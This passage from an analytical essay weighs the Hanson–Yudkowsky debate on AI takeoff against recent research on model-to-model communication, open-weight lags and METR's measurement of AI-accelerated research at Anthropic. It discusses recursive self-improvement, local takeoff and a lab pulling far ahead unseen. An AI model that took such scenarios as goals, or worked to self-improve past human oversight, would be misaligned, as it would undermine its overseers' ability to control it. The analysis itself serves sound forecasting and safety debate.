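The translator maps both sets of embeddings into a common space and back out. Training penalizes it if a second network can tell translated embeddings from real ones, if a round trip fails to return to its starting point, or if passages that were close together end up far apart. The translation works because the models arrange meanings in similar patterns. For most pairs of text models, the correct embedding was the closest of about 8,000 candidates to the translated one more than 90% of the time. Without translation, embeddings from models built on different base models almost never matched.

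Of all these experiments, this one counts most directly against the idea that separately trained AIs think in mutually unintelligible languages. However, the translator was trained on Wikipedia passages and search queries, and it did much worse on medical records, where accuracy for models built on different foundations ranged from 1% to 60%. Translating an embedding, which records what a passage is about, is also very different from transferring the ability to design an experiment.

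### Exchanging internal states

A language model caches its working state as it processes text. For each token at each layer, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, which it uses to generate the next word. Two copies of the same model can share this cache directly, but *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that different models generally need a trained translator.

In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) built a system in which two models read the same question, and a small network blends the first model's cache into the second's before the second answers. On a test of general science facts, a small Qwen model answered 39.2% of questions correctly on its own, 41.2% when a Llama model sent it a written analysis, and 47.8% with the Llama model's cache blended into its own.

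Across four tests in the same paper, the small Qwen model averaged about 37% alone and 48% with another model's cache. As a control, Fu and colleagues blended its cache with one from a second copy of itself, and it averaged 46.4%. Most of the gain therefore came from the extra network and its training, and only about 1.5 points came from sharing with a different model.

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this more directly by swapping in a cache from the wrong question. They gave one copy of a Qwen model some made-up facts and asked another copy about them. The second copy answered every question correctly when it had the right cache, but scored about 25% (chance with four options) when the cache held irrelevant facts, so copies can pass on facts this way. When they ran the same kind of test on Cache-to-Cache's released translator, they detected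 no transfer of information about the particular question.

A later translator may do better. In *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two models different halves of the evidence, so that neither could answer well alone. Across pairings of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, their translator averaged 52.4 points, compared with 48.9 for written messages. They trained the translator on correct answers but left the language models unchanged, so this training may explain some of the margin. The result suggests that models of different designs can share what they have just read, which favours Hanson, though written messages did nearly as well.

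These models are all variants of one architecture, the transformer, so the convergence on a common design that Hanson predicted has largely happened, but they still don't share an internal language. Fu and colleagues' translator works for one pair of models in one direction, so translating between every pair of ten models in both directions would take ninety translators. Fu and colleagues call scaling the method to many models an open problem.

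### Averaging two models

The simplest way to combine two networks is to average their parameters. This usually fails for networks that learned separately, and a small example shows why. Suppose two networks each return whatever number they receive. The first uses one unit for positive numbers, with weights of 1, and another for negative numbers, with weights of −1. The second has the same two units in the opposite order. Every averaged weight is zero, so the merged network always returns zero.

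Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly avoid this because their units start out in the same roles, and developers can often merge them and keep some of the skills of each. Models with different architectures don't have matching parameters to average. Mixing caches has a similar restriction. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) describes a way to mix the caches of larger and smaller Qwen models without training a translator, but it works only where the caches have the same dimensions. Merging is therefore a way to combine near-copies, which fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's.

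### Who controls the channel

In all these experiments, the researchers had access to both models and wanted the transfer to work. A company that owns a leading AI may want to prevent transfer, so easy sharing in a laboratory doesn't show that owners will choose to share. Merging requires a model's parameters, cache exchange requires its internal states, and soft labels require its token probabilities, all of which a company can keep to itself. Hard-label distillation requires only the model's answers, and a company has to give out some of those to sell the use of its AI, though it can limit how many each customer gets.

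## What the AI industry shows about leads and self-improvement

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions during their debate, and events have since settled several. A reviewer who went through them in 2023 judged that Hanson had done a little better overall, but thought that weighting the predictions differently could give anything from a draw to a large win for Hanson.

Hanson's view of Cyc, a project whose staff enter facts and rules by hand so that a program can reason with them, has held up badly. He admired its size and expected serious AI developers to import its knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky thought it understood almost nothing about the real world. Today's language models don't use Cyc. The emulations Hanson expected to arrive first seem about as far off as they did in 2008. He was closer than Yudkowsky on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI developers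 would share improvements.

The verdict on sharing is open to dispute. Developers converged on one architecture, and an improvement to it can help nearly everyone. But some readers of the review objected that developers mostly train each new system from scratch and reuse little of what older ones learned, as Yudkowsky would have expected. Both observations are correct, because engineers share methods far more than they transfer what one model has learned to another.

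Since the debate, Yudkowsky has written that events went further in his direction than he had argued, because systems that generalize widely needed so little architectural complexity and improved so fast with more computing power. He also conceded that he can now imagine AI reaching human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, and staying there for a while before any FOOM. The simplicity he points to counts against Hanson's picture of thousands of modules that each need separate work, but it also counts against a local takeoff, since rivals can copy a simple design more easily than a complicated one.

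### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky guessed in 2008 that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps one from 1996. He expected better algorithms to matter far more than hardware. Hanson wrote in the years after the debate that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. That describes the 2010s well. Neural networks were an old idea when researchers began training large ones on graphics chips around 2012, and the computing power used in the biggest training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

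More recent evidence fits Yudkowsky's view better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) reported that algorithmic progress had been the dominant source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, also wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even so, 10²⁶ operations would take about 32 million years on a computer doing a hundred billion a second, which is a generous figure for a desktop processor of 2008.

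Yudkowsky's guess was about running a mind, which takes far less computing power than training one. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best model that fits on a single graphics chip 23 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on one server ten points below. A modern chip is far more powerful than a 2008 desktop, so nobody has come close to what he described. Somebody may still find an algorithm that efficient, but the first systems to reach human level in demanding fields did so in data centres.

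Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with most of the gains coming from algorithms, because researchers need chips to find out which algorithms work. The likely leader is a company with a great deal of hardware, because rivals could learn its algorithms from a leaked conversation but would still lack its data centres. A small team with a brilliant idea would have to borrow or buy hardware to reach the same position.

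### How far ahead the leaders are

Hanson expected leaks and shared sources to keep developers close together, and so far they have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching a score and the release of each major open-weight model with the same score. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. A model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it, so by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

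Other measures give similar results. Mozilla cites an average gap of about four months between proprietary and open-weight models on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months. It is based on the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This task length was doubling every 5.5 months for proprietary models, so a 4.4-month lead is 0.8 of a doubling, and the leaders could handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models, so they were catching up on this measure.

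The leading proprietary models are also close to one another. On 1 September 2026 they held the first four places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Open-weight models held the next four, and only three points separated first place from fifth. An early lead in sales did not stop a competitor from growing faster, either. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's, which started out smaller, had been growing tenfold.

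A single figure for the gap leaves out a lot. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure old and new models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. The gap also varies with the kind of work. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 topped a ranking for building websites, but Anthropic's Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points in professional knowledge work, equivalent to winning about 63% of comparisons. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

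All these figures compare publicly available models, but a takeoff inside a laboratory would involve unreleased ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do. Trailing laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true lag could be longer or shorter than the public one. But a laboratory that stopped releasing its best work could get far ahead before anyone outside noticed.

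Withholding models would also protect against distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. These accusations come from competitors and do not show how much of the followers' speed comes from copying. If much of it does, the leader could extend its lead by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the income that pays for its chips, much as Hanson argued in 2014.

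If the lag stays at four months, faster progress gives the leader a larger advantage. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 16. If it doubles every week, the ratio is 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, counting four months as seventeen weeks.

The weakness of this calculation is that it assumes a fixed lag. A follower whose own research sped up would also copy faster, and if it stayed 0.8 of a doubling behind, as in Mozilla's figures, the leader's advantage would remain a factor of 1.74 at any speed. Faster research would shorten some delays, such as working out how a rival solved a problem, much more than others, such as building a data centre. The follower would also need AI that speeds up its research nearly as much as the leader's does, and the leader may be the only one with such AI.

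### How much AI speeds up AI research

The fullest evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR carried out the assessment. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full time, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

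METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

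When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This might mean that Anthropic is speeding up more than its rivals, as one would expect at the start of a local takeoff. METR offered more ordinary explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do.

METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. The redactions are also evidence about locality. Yudkowsky thought improvements would stay local because differently built AIs could not use one another's, but Anthropic evidently believes its rivals could use its improvements and therefore keeps them secret.

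A doubled pace does not by itself amount to a runaway process, since better tools can double the speed of research once without causing further speedups. METR measured a rise in output but not k, the multiplication factor Yudkowsky borrowed from Fermi's pile.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the process may well run away. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She first calculates how much faster researchers must be working to double overall progress. Suppose algorithms contribute growth a and training compute contributes growth c, for a total of a + c. If the total doubles to 2a + 2c while compute still contributes c, algorithms must contribute 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times as much as before. That is three times as much if the two had contributed equally, and two and a half times if compute had contributed half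 as much as algorithms.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of each, so with experiments fixed, a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Researchers working that much faster would produce better AI, which would speed them up again. Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

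The tenfold estimate depends heavily on the assumptions. If algorithms had already been contributing four times as much as compute, which would fit Kaplan's remark that algorithms dominated, they would need to speed up only 2.25 times, and labour about five times. If experiments matter more than labour, the estimate rises, but going any faster without more chips also becomes harder.

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, gives a reason for doubt in an analysis of Anthropic's data from the second quarter of 2026. Faster coding helps only until the rest of the work becomes the bottleneck. If coding took half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding could only double the speed. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's model. His argument applies less as AI takes over more than coding, but Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could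 not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. METR also warned that earlier progress might have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

However, the sceptical case has become harder to make. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could suggest one sudden jump and no lasting acceleration, but that this reading no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's team had not expected a large effect. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

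Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold at a doubling of progress caused by AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

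### Today's AI and Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky's claim that a machine able to do one demanding job could learn many others has held up well. In 2026, general-purpose models that also write software and answer legal questions proved conjectures that had been open for decades. He ruled out an economy of AIs that are each competent in a single trade, and none has appeared. That scenario was more accurate about gains spreading, since companies sell access to their models and engineers borrow one another's methods.

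No laboratory is following Yudkowsky's recommendation that an AI change itself only in ways that are provably safe. The closest thing is a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, which Kaplan welcomed in December. Each laboratory would commit not to train models past an agreed level until it could understand and monitor their behaviour well enough. This would slow progress for the sake of safety, as Yudkowsky wanted, but it relies on tests and human oversight rather than proofs.

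Progress so far looks most like the path on which researchers with partial insight improve a broadly capable system fairly smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this path was possible if the system already used huge amounts of hardware, as today's models do. On the reading that favours him, the industry is still on that path, because humans still direct the most important research and AI has yet to reach the point of doing AI theory by itself. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is automated by the end of that year. A sudden takeoff at that point would be consistent with most of Yudkowsky's account, though he said in 2008 that this path would count somewhat against him.

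On the other reading, the industry has already gone further than Yudkowsky allowed. He expected smooth progress to reach average human ability at most, and he ruled out the possibility that developers could push an AI past very smart humans without setting off an intelligence explosion. Today's models have settled questions that the best mathematicians had failed to answer, and they reached that level through years of steady work by their developers. Yudkowsky later conceded that AI might stay somewhat above human level for a while, which comes close to accepting the possibility he had ruled out.

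Yudkowsky could reply that the AI he excluded had no insight into its own workings, while today's models do a growing share of AI research and are beginning to gain some. This is fair, but if any period of slow progress can count as the lead-up to an explosion, his exclusion rules out very little. It would clearly fail if AI did nearly all AI research better than the best humans, yet progress stayed slow enough for people to follow for years. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how much of the research AI performs, which would help show when AI reaches that stage.
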